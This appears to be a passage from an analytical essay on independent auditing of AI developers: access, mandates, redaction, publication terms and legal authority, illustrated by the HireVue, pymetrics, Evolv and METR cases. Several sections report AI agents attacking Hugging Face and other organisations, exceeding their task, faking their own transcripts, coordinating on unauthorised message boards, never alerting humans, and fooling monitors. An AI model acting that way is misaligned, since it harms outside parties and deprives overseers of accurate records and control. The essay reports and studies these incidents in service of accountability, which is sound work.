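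An investigator needs more access than an auditor would need to refute a claim about refusals, because the investigator also has to explain why the failure happened. A transcript can show that an agent attacked a website, but not whether training had rewarded similar behaviour or whether the agent would have done something worse if it had the chance.

METR got part of what it had asked for. It worked at OpenAI for six days, unpaid, and published its findings on 26 August, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. It established that about 700 agents had joined the attack and concluded that they were trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. METR could not check that explanation by putting the main model involved in a slightly different situation, because it had no access to the model. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access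 either. The transcripts also needed checking, since 7% of those METR examined were spoofed.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers object that deep access puts their trade secrets at risk. They also say it endangers the public, because anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards. Google also told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and the limits of black-box testing weaken it, but the concern about theft is more serious.

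*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including theft of the model, tampering with it, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after it is no longer needed. The defence think tank RUSI published the report with Google's support, after workshops that included AI companies and evaluators.

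METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems that involved some of these risks. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page that AI had helped to write. A bug silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its access key, and used the key for three weeks to run public models. This used up about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR didn't notice sooner partly because its normal work involves very heavy usage and many odd error messages.

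In May, a group of hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. During the same period, a bug in METR's public website exposed a database of unpublished test data. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but somebody had mistakenly added output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher reported the bug. METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered it, and believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

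METR sorts its data into four classes by sensitivity and restricts access to the two most sensitive. This system helped in March, because the careless researcher had no sensitive access. It partly failed in May, when sensitive data ended up in the wrong class. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public website from its internal systems. Both incidents are reasons to let an auditor hold as little data as possible, but neither shows that auditors can't examine a model safely on the developer's premises.

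Tests can also cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from, or while using, outside evaluators' test environments and broken into the systems of three organisations. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests. But developers have the same problem with their own tests, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

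Developers already accept a good deal of risk from their own staff. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly hire from one another. It therefore makes sense to compare the risk from an auditor with that from an employee with similar access.

Auditors can get most kinds of deep access without taking anything away. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which an auditor could run almost any white-box analysis while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In another version, the auditor builds its tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one. These designs need care, because somebody could reconstruct the weights from certain outputs. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried a system in which neither side sees the other's secrets,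 though only on small models not in commercial use.

Auditors who need more freedom can work at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 of them, from about 80 countries. Buyers of companies use "clean teams", whose members may read confidential files but take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. An audit firm could likewise clear two people to read about training methods and let the rest of the team see only those two people's conclusions. Hurel and colleagues want the industry to agree on standard tiers of access, each with security measures that match its risks, and to give evaluators only the access they need, and only for as long as they need it.

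When an auditor works on site, the developer may be able to watch the tests and prepare its next model for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that keep the developer from observing or influencing the auditor's work.

These safeguards make it hard for a developer to cite security as a reason to refuse all deep access, though it may have good grounds to refuse a copy of its weights. Security is an even weaker reason to refuse interviews or minutes, since an auditor can read the minutes of a release decision in a locked room. Few AI auditors have legal power to demand access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against the company, in line with accounting standards. An auditor could then report that it had asked for the training records and not received them, if its contract lets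 it publish this.

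## Who sets the question, the standard and the timing

An auditor's mandate is the question it may answer, the standard it applies and the time it has. A developer that sets all three can shape the finding without hiding a document or pressuring anyone. For example, an auditor with access to every record in a company can still find nothing unwelcome if it was hired only to check that the records exist.

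Suppose a company sells ten hiring tools, two of them biased, and asks a perfect auditor to examine one. If the auditor picks at random, it has a one in five chance of finding a biased tool. If the company knows which tools are biased and picks the one to be examined, that chance can fall to zero. A lenient standard can also protect a biased tool, because the auditor measures the bias correctly but is allowed to object only if it exceeds a limit the tool is sure to stay under. An auditor that starts late may find the bias only after employers have rejected thousands of people.

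### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. In April and May 2020, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) audited one use of the software. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers "pre-built" assessments for people early in their careers, which score general qualities such as adaptability. In the use it studied, the highest-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

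ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail them. It then drew up a list of fixes with HireVue and read documents on how the company tests its models. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* noted that the report contains no analysis of code or training data. ORCAA left out custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as a candidate's future sales, and it relied on HireVue's account of which fixes the company had made.

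The interviews and follow-up did find a problem. HireVue's software passed about 5% of videos to a human scorer because they contained too little to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a main cause. HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers, then let the algorithm score them. This closed the gap because the software no longer passed those answers to people, but it doesn't show whether minority applicants got better or worse scores as a result.

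ORCAA concluded that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In its press release of 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) quoted this as "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised", which made a finding about one use sound like a finding about the company's products. The release also described what ORCAA had examined, but called it "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall", and had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging case because auditors learn more from hard ones. A clean result on the hardest case would be good evidence about the easier ones, but ORCAA never said this case was the hardest.

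ORCAA wrote that HireVue ensures "every assessment" meets the main legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age, although ORCAA had run no tests of its own.

Readers had to accept a legal agreement before they could check the press release against the report. Engler (2021), in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, thought HireVue had misrepresented the audit but could not quote the relevant passages because the agreement prohibited sharing the document in any way. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, disputed the charge.

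It is unclear who kept the question so narrow. Raji and colleagues say that HireVue controlled the scope. HireVue's chief data scientist told The Markup (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021) that the company was open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. Engler read the report as evidence that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, declined to comment. She did tell The Markup that she most often loses work because lawyers fear that if an audit finds a problem the company can't fix, the company can no longer plausibly deny knowing about it. A company with that fear has good reason to keep an audit's question narrow.

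### pymetrics and Northeastern University

Another hiring company, pymetrics, used applicants' play in online games to predict who would suit a job. It claimed that it tested every model before use and released only those that passed the four-fifths rule. In March 2020 it signed a contract with Northeastern University to have researchers there check that claim.

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes the audit's terms in unusual detail. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and it paid in full before the researchers delivered their findings. They could publish results that reflected badly on the company after giving it 30 days to fix any problem, but they could not publish its code, data or manuals. The lead auditor, Christo Wilson, also promised not to take a job with a competitor. The contract, budget and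 work plan are on Wilson's web page, *Algorithm Audits*.

The researchers saw the source code and the working files for seven finished models, five of which pymetrics had picked at random. They did not tell the company which tests they would run. They set out to answer five questions:

- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as the company's documents describe, for both sexes and five racial and ethnic groups?
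- Do the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could corrupted or deliberately biased data get an unfair model past the test?
- Does the company have checks that would catch human error?
- Do assumptions made in preparing the data, such as how to fill in missing values, distort the test?

The company passed all five, but an audit like this could have embarrassed it. The most persuasive part is the attempt to cheat the test, in which the researchers fed the system malicious data and could not get it to produce a biased model. They also found that the method for filling in missing values affected some groups more than others, but established that this made no real difference to the outcome.

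But the researchers had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule, the list of groups, or the decision to test for bias after training instead of preventing it earlier. They also agreed not to look at combinations of groups, such as Black men or Asian women. They left out models customised for particular clients and the company's yearly checks on models already in use. They also left out whether the games predict anything about job performance, because as computer scientists they felt unqualified to judge that.

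The four-fifths rule, which they agreed not to question, has limits as a standard. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it flags some harmless practices while missing some that deserve scrutiny. A tool that passes 70% of men and 57% of women meets the rule, with a ratio of 0.81. One that passes 4% of men and 3% of women fails it, with a ratio of 0.75, although the gap is only one percentage point.

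Ryan Carrier, who heads the auditing organisation ForHumanity, doubted that reports like those on HireVue and pymetrics were audits at all. He called them "a consulting gig" because no agreed standards governed them (HR Brew, *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022). That seems harsh on the Northeastern team, who designed their own tests and could publish a failure. The team's paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues), lists four pymetrics employees as co-authors, which looks bad, but a footnote states that they contributed background and discussion and did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* judged the pymetrics audit much more thorough than ORCAA's, but noted that the researchers had not published bias figures for the finished models.

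Figures for real applicants came out six years after the audit. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had scored between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a comfortable ratio of 0.90. But when each position was assessed separately, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

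Pooling data across employers hides bias because differences in opposite directions cancel out. If one employer's model recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, and another's does the reverse, each has a ratio of 0.67 but the pooled ratio is 1. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had pooled the data and found no cause for concern. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, wrote that the new study criticized the question the company had asked, since nobody disputed its arithmetic.

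The 2020 audit could still have been right about everything it covered. Before release, pymetrics tested each model on a group of people who had already played the games. Applicants for a given job may have differed from that group, so a model could pass the test and still have an adverse impact in use. Some of the positions may also have had customised models. Bommasani and colleagues don't establish which explanation is right, and about 60% of applicants had not stated their race. But the audit's mandate left out the company's yearly checks, which used real applicants and were an obvious place to look for the problem.

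### The developer's argument and the auditor's own

Wilson and colleagues tested a developer's claim against the standard the developer had chosen. Many reviews of frontier AI also start from the developer's case, including METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports. An auditor can instead decide what could go wrong and gather its own evidence.

A developer might claim that its model refuses to help make weapons. A reviewer of the developer's argument might show that the test requests were too simple. An auditor building its own assessment might start from how a small group with some knowledge of chemistry would use the model, and find that it helps them buy equipment without attracting attention, which the developer had never thought of as help. The developer could then reply that its claim didn't cover buying equipment. An auditor busy with its own tests may also never notice a miscount of refusals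 in the system card.

The mandate also determines whether the auditor examines a model or a company. Brundage and colleagues want audits of whole companies, because risk comes from software, hardware and management together, and a model can do harm without reaching a customer. A contract that covers only "deployed products" would exclude a stronger model that the company's engineers use internally to write code, even if that model posed a greater risk.

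| Mandate | What the auditor may find | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review the developer's argument | Weak inferences, missing or badly designed tests | A danger the developer never considered |
| Build an independent assessment | Dangers the developer overlooked | Errors in the developer's own evidence |
| Audit one model | How that model behaves | Riskier internal models, poor security, bad decisions |
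| Audit the organisation | Gaps between teams, and between policy and practice | A fault in one model that only long testing would reveal |

An audit of a whole organisation on the budget of a model test would probably do everything badly. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may specialise, as long as other audits cover the rest of the company.

### Claims precise enough to contradict

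Wilson and colleagues could test pymetrics' claim because it was precise. Pymetrics said the lowest group's pass rate would be at least four-fifths of the highest group's, and it specified the groups, the score cut-offs and the set of people to which this applied. One released model with a ratio of 0.7 would have refuted the claim. Had pymetrics claimed only that its models were fair, it could have answered any bad result with a different definition of fairness.

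An auditor needs to know which system a claim covers, what measure applies, and what result, under what conditions, would make the claim false. A developer can take advantage of this by being precise about small matters and vague about large ones. The ratio in pymetrics' promise was exact, but it did not measure whether the games picked good employees.

In September 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, argued that claims about losing control of AI are mostly still vague, so talk of "verifying" and "auditing" them is premature. In Cotra's view, every company needs to be held to common technical standards, and writing them requires knowing how large the risk is now, what each company does about it and how well that works. No company's public claims cover all the important questions. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just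 better at the tests. Even a forecast for the next few months is uncertain, because AI that improves itself could change the situation suddenly.

Cotra concludes that the most urgent need is much more concrete evidence. Outside investigators should act like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and finding inventive ways to test them. Publishing the evidence would let companies learn from one another, since social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately. It would also bring in scientists who stand to gain much less than company staff do from moving fast. Publication has limits, however. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

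Cotra still regards auditing safety policies as valuable. The difficulty with putting evidence first is that companies won't stop releasing models while the science matures. Investigators who publish evidence without a standard can show that something alarming happened, but not that a developer broke a commitment. The developer can then welcome the findings without changing anything.

### Checking a company against its own framework

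Some claims are already precise enough to check because they concern what a company does, not how dangerous its models are. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an independent third party check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. If the framework requires a test before every release, a reviewer can establish whether the test took place without first deciding how to measure the risk of losing control of a model. The AI companies Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

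Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to make companies keep more of their promises and to reassure people inside and outside them. They also expect costs, security risks and some damaged reputations, which practices from other industries could partly reduce. Anyone setting up a review has six things to decide:

- who conducts it
- which sources of information the reviewer uses
- how the reviewer assesses compliance
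- what outsiders learn about the result
- how a finding affects decisions to develop or release a model
- when the review takes place

For each of these, the paper suggests minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches, so a company could be ambitious about information and minimalist about publication. The choices matter because a reviewer who sees only what managers select, and only after the release, and who reports to those same managers is close to the procedural checker who asks for a dated test report.

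A compliance review also doesn't cover whether the framework is any good, which Homewood and colleagues treat as a separate "adequacy review". A developer that promises little can therefore comply fully, just as a New York employer can comply with Local Law 144 while using a biased tool.

The developer can also rewrite the framework that the reviewer applies. Suppose a framework forbids releasing a model that scores above 50% on a weapons test. If a new model scores 55%, the developer can raise the limit to 60% and then release the model. A reviewer who reads the current framework will find that the release complied with it.

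A better mandate would require the reviewer to apply the version of the company's rules in force when the result came in, and to list every later change with its date. The company could still weaken its rules, but readers of the review would see the change. The reviewer could conclude that the new limit is too high only in an adequacy review or by applying a standard from outside the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies. If a statute sets the standard, the developer can't change it between the test and the release.

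### Short test windows

Timing limited what Apollo Research could report about two of Anthropic's models. In 2025 it tested a different version of Claude Opus 4 from the one Anthropic released, and in 2026 it had at most nine working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before the system card came out.

A short window also favours the developer, because bad results take longer to confirm than good ones. Suppose a standard set of tests takes five days. If nothing looks wrong, the auditor can write its report on the sixth. If the model seems to have sabotaged a task, the auditor needs another week to rule out a bug in the test, try variations and ask the developer for an explanation. With a deadline on day eight, the auditor can report the reassuring result but can mention the alarming one only as a matter for further work, even if nobody intended that outcome.

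The Northeastern researchers had a summer to work, and no launch depended on when they finished. Periodic audits could give an AI auditor similar conditions because they aren't tied to a release date. But a developer that releases six models a year and is audited once will release most of them without a new audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend periodic audits for things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, extra reviews triggered by a new release or a serious incident, and constant automated monitoring for small changes to the product.

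Event-triggered audits require someone to decide what counts as an event. A developer with that power could avoid an audit by calling a much stronger model a minor update. The contract could instead name triggers that an outsider can recognise, such as a model scoring well above its predecessor on an agreed test, and give the auditor a minimum number of days with the final version before release. Developers will object that every extra week costs them money and lets a rival get ahead. That objection is fair if one company accepts the delay alone, but much weaker if all of them accept it.

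### Following what turns up

No contract can anticipate everything an auditor will find. ORCAA's audit of HireVue began with people's worries and led to an analysis of which videos went to human scorers. If that analysis had suggested that HireVue's custom assessments had the same fault, ORCAA would have needed to go beyond the use it had agreed to audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust an audit's scope as issues emerge.

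Developers may fear that this lets auditors search for problems without a specific reason, at the company's expense. A contract could address that by reserving, say, a fifth of the budget for the auditor to spend on whatever looks suspicious, and requiring written reasons for anything beyond that. If the developer refused a justified request, the auditor would report it, as it would a refusal of access. With such a reserve and no list of forbidden questions, the Northeastern researchers could have spent a few weeks studying how pymetrics' models treated actual applicants.

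## Who controls publication

Pymetrics let the Northeastern researchers publish a failing result, but auditors of frontier AI have often accepted worse terms. Some contracts let the developer block a report by withholding approval, and others let it redact particular information. Either right can keep a sound finding from reaching anyone outside, and makes a report with no negative findings harder to interpret.

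### Terms of publication, from weakest to strongest

| Terms | What happens to an adverse finding | What a reader may infer from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Full confidentiality | Only the developer hears it | Nothing, not even whether an audit took place |
| Approval right | The public hears it if the developer agrees | Very little, because the developer may have blocked a report |
| Unlimited redaction | A report appears, but the developer may remove any non-public detail | Little about any particular fact |
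| Redaction in fixed categories | The developer may remove only listed kinds of information, such as trade secrets | The auditor had no bad news that it could tell without those kinds of information |
| Right to say that redactions mattered | The developer may remove details, but not the auditor's warning that they were important | The auditor did not think the missing details important to its conclusions |
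| Free publication | The auditor decides what to publish | The auditor found nothing, did not look, or chose not to say |

Only if the developer can redact the report does the auditor need the right to tell readers that the redactions mattered. This right is more valuable than a rule limiting redactions to fixed categories, because a developer can stretch a category like "trade secrets" a long way without readers noticing. But a warning doesn't tell readers what is missing, so an auditor should want both the right and the rule.

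METR ran its early tests of GPT-4 under full confidentiality. By November 2025, OpenAI let it publish, but METR opened its evaluation of the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a "note on independence", where it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR (2026) included the same note in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol the following June. The notes help readers decide how far to trust a report, but they can only appear on reports that OpenAI has approved.

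Outsiders would struggle to notice a blocked report, because they may not know that the work took place. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the unreleased model by a codename. This protects launch plans, which a developer has good reason to keep secret, but it also means that nobody outside can compare the evaluations METR started with those it published.

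METR has published freely when it needed nothing from the developer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations, 12 in partnership with a developer and three with no company involvement. Those three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone could download. Nobody could veto them, although developers sometimes threaten uninvited researchers with legal action. To publish as freely about a closed model, METR would have to give up access to unreleased versions and the model's hidden reasoning.

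### The Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated better terms for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, the study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It first wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could use. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need any company's approval. METR gave the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. It called these terms a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

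It also disclosed the powers the companies kept. A company could leave the project silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its information. It could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were redacted without notice to readers.

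METR also made concessions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR explained that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this had affected the silent-exit option and smaller decisions, but it wrote that it still stood by its claims and conclusions. It acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

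Leaving out weak and marginal claims is ordinary good practice, but METR decided which claims those were while trying to keep the companies' goodwill, and readers cannot check its decisions. One commenter on METR's summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

These terms did allow METR to publish unfavourable findings. It published its conclusion about rogue deployments and warned that agents would probably be able to make them much more robust within months. METR's report also drew on a test of Anthropic's internal defences by the researcher David Rein. According to *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026), Rein found that agents had overly broad permissions, that some cloud jobs ran outside the monitoring system, and that the monitors were trivial to fool.

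### Leaving without a trace

If companies can withdraw from an assessment without disclosure, the published report can make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join and the auditor reaches adverse findings about four of them, a rate of 40%. If two of those four secretly withdraw, the report covers eight companies, two with adverse findings, and the rate falls to 25%. If all four withdrew, the reported rate would be zero, even though the report contained nothing false.

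In general, if a share *a* of companies have adverse findings and a share *w* of those companies withdraw, the published rate of adverse findings is *a*(1 − *w*)/(1 − *aw*), assuming that all companies with good results stay. If half of the six companies with good results also left, perhaps because the work took too much staff time, the report would cover five companies, two with adverse findings, and the rate would still be 40%.

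The auditor could limit the damage by announcing, before it has any results, how many companies have joined. A reader who knows that ten joined and eight remain can work out that between 20% and 40% had adverse findings. Naming the companies would be better still, because readers could then see which ones left. Some companies would probably refuse to join on these terms.

METR's report gave an overall judgement about the industry rather than a rate, so a company's withdrawal would have removed evidence without changing any percentage. METR named four participants, but under its terms readers could not have told whether a fifth had started and then withdrawn. The option to withdraw silently can also influence a report when no company uses it, because an auditor has a reason to soften a harsh paragraph if they think it will make a company withdraw and take back everything it has provided.

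### Redaction summary statements

METR has been trying to find a way for readers to trust a report after a developer has removed information from it. In August 2025, it published an evaluation of GPT-5 after OpenAI reviewed the text. Sato, a METR staff member, later listed the redactions in a forum comment. They covered details and wording of METR's assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report.

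Sato wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight. But because details of the checklist were missing, readers had to take METR's word for how far OpenAI's answers supported its measurements.

By 2026 METR was putting a similar assurance, called a "redaction summary statement", at the top of its reports. When a developer wants to remove something, METR first tries to agree with the developer on how to tell readers what kind of information is missing. If they can't agree, and METR thinks the missing information is important, it qualifies the statement. An unqualified statement means that, apart from redactions noted in the text, METR believes the developer removed nothing important to its conclusions.

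A developer that deletes a fact risks a warning on the first page that may look worse than the fact, which gives the auditor some leverage. The warning matters more when a developer removes a lot, as Anthropic did in METR's November 2026 assessment. The arrangement works only if the developer accepts it before knowing the findings, because otherwise the developer could redact the warning.

The test of what is "important to our conclusions" is narrow, though. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model attacked outside companies, and the developer removes the fact that it attacked nine of them. The conclusion is still true, so the auditor could honestly issue an unqualified statement, but most readers would have wanted to know the number. The statement also covers only what the developer removed, not questions the auditor wasn't allowed to ask or claims it decided not to make.

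### OpenAI and the Hugging Face investigation

All these limits mattered when OpenAI let outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the conditions. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in a general way. It could redact any other non-public information, which meant almost all the evidence, since they were investigating internal transcripts.

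The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a fair question, though also the one most likely to produce an excuse. The answer was partly yes, because an estimated 30–40% of the target programs could not be hacked in the intended way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

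The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI had disclosed in a conference talk that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either. OpenAI told them it chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. That date makes sense for an inquiry into the attack, but it leaves out some of what the public most needed to know about OpenAI.

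Within those limits, the investigators could report a great deal. Roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

OpenAI redacted some details to protect its intellectual property. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed context about how it had trained and used the main model. It redacted the absolute counts from a chart of how often the agents' systems reset, and the investigators warned that they might have rounded the numbers in a way they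 chose not to describe. They noted many of these redactions where they occurred and gave the report an unqualified summary statement.

OpenAI's influence went beyond redaction. It received six drafts in three weeks, and the investigators changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its comments. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), both reports came out on the same day, with OpenAI's running to 37 pages and the investigators' to 91. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* called the investigators' report "independent".

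The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. METR acknowledged that this had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but the investigators stood by their substantive claims. They were unpaid, but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI for the analysis.

Critics online thought the team was far too small and its questions far too narrow. They objected that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. Some argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse to invite the authors back. They thought OpenAI gained a reputation for welcoming scrutiny at little risk to itself. Most of these critics praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI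 for the terms.

The critics are right about the word "independent", at least as this reference uses it. But if METR and Redwood had refused the terms, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account. The investigation's timeline also suggests that limited access can grow. OpenAI first invited the team for two days and gave it about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. The investigators asked for more, but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe the gaps. In their draft of 7 August, they warned that the transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack.

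OpenAI checked this, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and invited the team back to examine about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team had already seen. The final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' message board. The investigators learned only on that last visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts. The right to publish a limitation had helped them obtain the missing evidence, but it would not have helped if OpenAI had preferred an embarrassing caveat to handing over the data.

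Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called the exercise an excellent precedent. It is a good precedent for bringing outsiders in early and showing them raw transcripts. Other developers could also cite it to justify choosing the dates, excluding their safeguards and editing the result.

### Evolv's two reports

Evolv Technologies sells AI weapons scanners to schools and stadiums. According to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*, the company had boasted that the scanners could detect all types of weapons, including guns, knives and explosives. In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, based at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's Express scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio.

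The test produced two reports. Evolv released a 25-page version, in which the scanner performed relatively well, and withheld a 52-page version. The longer version became public in autumn 2022 only because someone mistakenly released it to the technology firm IPVM in response to a public records request. According to the television station NBC Chicago, it showed that the scanner detected most guns but missed two very small handguns on two attempts, and detected only 58% of knives. The university refused the station's own request for a copy.

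Journalists also reported that Evolv had influenced the outside test report itself. Even without that allegation, Evolv's choice of which report to release was enough to mislead a buyer. The testers had found and recorded the problem, but a school that read the 25 released pages had no reason to suspect that another 27 existed. If Evolv had blacked out a paragraph instead, the school would at least have known to ask questions.

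In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner at a New York school. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity after a stabbing, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50%, according to a court filing described in Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*. In November 2024, about two years after the longer report became public, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv had made false claims about the scanner's ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. Its proposed settlement would ban such unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts. Buyers could have judged the claim about knives much sooner if the testers had been free to publish.

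### What a developer should be able to remove

A company in Evolv's position can reasonably argue that a full test report would help someone planning a shooting by showing which handgun the scanner misses and where on the body to carry it. But a school needs to know that the scanner misses 42% of knives, and that figure helps an attacker much less. A contract could let the company remove the gun model and how the tester carried it, but forbid it to remove detection rates.

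Redaction in fixed categories means that the contract lists the kinds of information a developer may remove, and everything else stays. The pymetrics contract came close to this, since it protected only the company's code, data and manuals. For a frontier developer, the list might cover details that help people break safeguards, training methods that rivals could copy, and other companies' confidential information. In the Hugging Face report, for example, the investigators left out some search terms because the terms named outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the attack.

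A developer doesn't need the power to delete text to get factual errors in a report corrected, though developers often give such errors as a reason to review it. Their comments are useful because auditors make mistakes. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A developer can point out a mistake like this and leave the auditor to decide whether to change the text, as the four companies did with the Frontier Risk Report.

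Limiting redactions to fixed categories works only if someone checks how the developer applies them. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited quotations of the agents' reasoning, which rivals might use to train their own models. It gave the same reason for removing part of an agent's name. There may be a good explanation, but outsiders can't judge because giving it might reveal the secret. A contract could require the developer to name the category for every redaction and let the auditor substitute a less precise statement, such as "several hundred" for an exact count. A person with clearance from both sides could settle disputes within a few days.

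Negotiating all this takes time, which investigators may not have after an incident. METR and Redwood reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work that evening, which would have been difficult if lawyers had first had to define a trade secret. It is also impossible to list in advance everything that an unprecedented incident will bring up. In an emergency, unlimited redaction may be acceptable for the sake of speed, provided the investigators can say when a redaction mattered. A developer has no such excuse in a yearly audit, where both sides have months to agree on a list.

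## Legal authority and the consequences of an adverse finding

OpenAI chose which details of the Hugging Face investigation the public could read, and no law made it act on the findings. Most outside examiners of AI are in a similar position. They publish what their contracts allow and hope that someone with power over the developer takes notice. Authority, the last condition an auditor may need, is the legal power to compel evidence or attach consequences to an adverse finding.

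### Three powers

A law can grant some kinds of authority and leave out others, so it helps to separate three powers:

- The power to compel evidence. The developer must hand over records, answer questions or open its model to tests, and faces a penalty if it refuses.
- The power to oblige a response. The developer must fix the fault by a certain date, or explain in writing why it won't.
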